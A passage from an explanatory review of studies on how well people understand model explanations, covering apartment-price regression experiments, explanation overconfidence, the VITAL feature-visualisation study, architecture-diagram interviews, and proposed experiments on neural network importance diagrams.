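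The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predictions were far too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure had a better chance of working out what had gone wrong. Yet for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, their estimates were closer to the model's inflated prediction than those of people who couldn't see the figure.

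The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The distance of people's estimates from the model's prediction did not differ significantly between those who saw the coefficients and those who didn't. Those who saw them estimated the actual price less accurately, and people without a model were more accurate than both groups.

The second experiment used prices a tenth as high, in case people had simply been confused by New York prices, and produced nearly the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, then had a chance to revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

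weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who raises their estimate from $800,000 to $900,000 after seeing a prediction of $1,000,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice also didn't differ meaningfully between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. But people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. They may have noticed the unusual number of bathrooms while making their first estimate, before the coefficients could distract them.

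To test this idea, the fourth experiment gave some people a note pointing out the unusual apartments. Among people without the note, those who saw the coefficients again corrected the mistakes less often, but the note almost eliminated this difference. This suggests that they had overlooked the bathrooms rather than noticed them and trusted the model anyway. All the mistakes were of this one kind, so the effect may differ for other errors.

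Linear regression is equivalent to a network without hidden layers, and a diagram of that network would show its coefficients as lines from the inputs to the output. Even eight coefficients seem to have been too many for readers. In an unplanned analysis, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw all eight were the worst at guessing the model's predictions. A diagram with hidden units has more numbers, so it could distract readers from an unusual case at least as much.

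Another common mistake is inferring information that a display doesn't contain. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked 200 people about four types of explanation: the structure of the model, a picture of its decision boundaries, feature importance scores, and counterfactuals, which are the smallest changes to a case that would give the desired result. The model was either a decision tree or a logistic regression, which does the same calculation as a single hidden unit with an S-shaped activation function.

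For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it showed and one about something it left out. For example, a counterfactual shows which inputs to change but not how important they are to the model. People understood importance scores and decision boundaries better than the other two types, but were also more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them.

People who answered correctly were more confident than people who didn't, but only on statements about information the explanation contained. On statements about missing information, people who drew unsupported conclusions were more confident than those who recognised the limits of the explanation.

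A neural interpretation diagram could easily encourage the same mistake. A reader who sees a thick line from an input to a hidden unit may conclude that the input matters in every case, without noticing that the diagram doesn't show whether the unit is active.

### Changes that might help

Pointing out unusual cases is the best-supported remedy, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared people who saw a note about them with people who didn't in a single experiment. Software that draws a network could similarly mark inputs outside the range of the training data, or combinations that rarely occur there. Asking readers for their own estimate first may also help, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from comparing separate experiments.

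Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits explicitly and adding a second explanation to cover what the first leaves out. A chart of Shapley values could have a caption saying that the bars don't show the effect of changing an input. For the example network at (1, 1, −2), a small graph next to the chart could show how the output depends on x3. The line would stay at 3 until x3 reached −1, then fall by 1 for every further increase of 1 in x3. Readers could use this graph to answer the question that most of Collaris and colleagues' participants got wrong.

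A second display also gives readers more to take in, which was the apparent problem in the apartment experiments. As a compromise, Collaris and colleagues suggest a bar chart that hides how the contributions add up until the reader asks to see it. They also suggest showing the uncertainty of the scores, since most software only estimates Shapley values.

In Wang and colleagues' graphs, each node has a short label, and the full sentence appears when the reader points at it. Ten people who had tried an early version complained that full sentences made it feel like reading the text again, and that large graphs required too much dragging. One of them proposed a limit of three or four layers with three to five nodes each, or 9 to 20 nodes in total. That limit is only one person's preference, but Ameisen and colleagues' acronym graph still had 55 nodes after they pruned it with their default settings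 and before anyone grouped the nodes.

These remedies may not work in a network diagram. Reversing the waterfall plot and swapping the sides of the force plot did not improve people's answers, though those changes also seemed sensible.

### Hidden units and connections

No controlled experiment appears to have tested whether people correctly read a neural network diagram whose lines or nodes show importance. The closest studies cover separate parts of the task, such as recognising what a unit responds to or interpreting the symbols in an architecture diagram.

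*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) studies pictures of what single units respond to in real image classifiers. The usual method starts with a random image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase the unit's activation. The results often contain repetitive patterns that people can't recognise. *VITAL* instead adjusts the image until it produces activations like those from real photographs.

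To compare the two sets of activations, the program sorts both from smallest to largest and calculates the mean squared difference between values of equal rank. If the artificial image gives 1, 5 and 2 and the photographs give 4, 0 and 3, the sorted lists are 1, 2, 5 and 0, 3, 4. Each pair differs by 1, so the mean squared difference is 1. For units inside the network, the program also multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit, to keep background details such as grass out of a picture of a unit that detects ears.

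Fifty-eight people compared these pictures with those from older methods. Their tasks were:

1. Given the name of a class, such as a breed of dog, they rated how well a picture of its output unit matched the name.
2. For a hidden unit, they rated how well a picture matched the photographs that activate the unit most.
3. They described a picture of an output unit in their own words, without seeing the name of the class. A program then measured how close the description was to the name.

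In both rating tasks, *VITAL* received about ten times as many high scores as the other methods. Descriptions of its pictures were also closer to the correct name, with a median similarity more than 0.2 higher. Its worst pictures (the bottom 5%) reached a similarity of almost 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the other methods.

The third task is the most convincing, because nothing in it gave the answer away. But it covered only output units, which have a known correct name. For hidden units, people only judged whether a picture resembled certain photographs. That comparison favours *VITAL*, which uses photographs of the same kind to make its pictures. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people can work out for themselves what a hidden unit detects.

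Görgün and colleagues also drew small diagrams that connect a class to its three most relevant hidden units. For zebras, the units seemed to detect stripes and fur texture. The researchers chose these labels themselves. None of the three tasks tested whether people understood how several units work together to produce an answer.

There is even less evidence about how well readers understand displays of connections. *NeuroViz* (2026) presents a tool that animates how a network calculates its output and updates its weights during training. Its user study compares the tool with six others on usability and on perceived workload, trust and transparency. Such ratings can help to improve software, but they don't measure whether someone has understood a weight correctly, and Wang and colleagues' results are a reason not to use them as a substitute for testing that.

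Marshall and colleagues' interviews with twelve people about architecture diagrams offer some clues about what confuses readers. The interviewees disagreed about the number of circles and much else. Their agreement on which diagrams they liked was only 0.09, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Unexplained symbols frustrated nine of them, and one complained that inconsistent colours suggested differences that probably didn't exist.

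An importance diagram conveys information through colour, width and sometimes size, so a missing legend could be a bigger problem there. But the interviews can't show how often people misread a diagram, because the researchers deliberately did not check whether their answers were right.

The same team later turned its findings into guidelines. Marshall, Freitas and Jay report in *An evidence-based guidance framework for neural network system diagrams* that participants in an experiment found the guidelines useful and easy to use. Papers whose diagrams follow the guidelines also receive more citations than papers whose diagrams violate them. This is weak evidence that the diagrams are easier to understand, because authors who take care over their diagrams probably take care over the rest of the paper too.

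Nobody seems to have tested how well readers understand attribution graphs, although experts take hours to interpret them. Interventions in the model only test whether a graph is accurate. Patel and colleagues note that, unlike their program, people who trace circuits often work backwards from the output. An experiment could test whether working backwards leads people to the important paths or makes them miss others.

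A first study wouldn't need a large model. *Does This Have a Particular Meaning?* (2024) describes an exercise in which four people looked at pictures of ordinary networks and marked everything that seemed meaningful or confusing. Repeating the exercise with a neural interpretation diagram could show which questions are worth testing on a larger group.

A controlled experiment could then use a network as small as the example, because simple arithmetic gives the correct answers. One group could see lines whose width shows the weights, another could see the same lines with width showing the patching scores at (1, 1, 1), and a third could see only the equation. Each group could answer questions such as whether removing h1 would raise or lower the output (it would lower it by 3) and whether a small increase in x2 would change the output (it would not).

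A study of these displays should include some questions that the diagram can't answer. For example, someone who sees only the patching scores can't tell what would happen if x3 fell to −2, because the scores don't show when h2 switches off. Researchers could offer "the diagram doesn't show this" as an answer and ask participants how confident they are, to find out whether readers of network diagrams are as overconfident as Xuan and colleagues' participants were.
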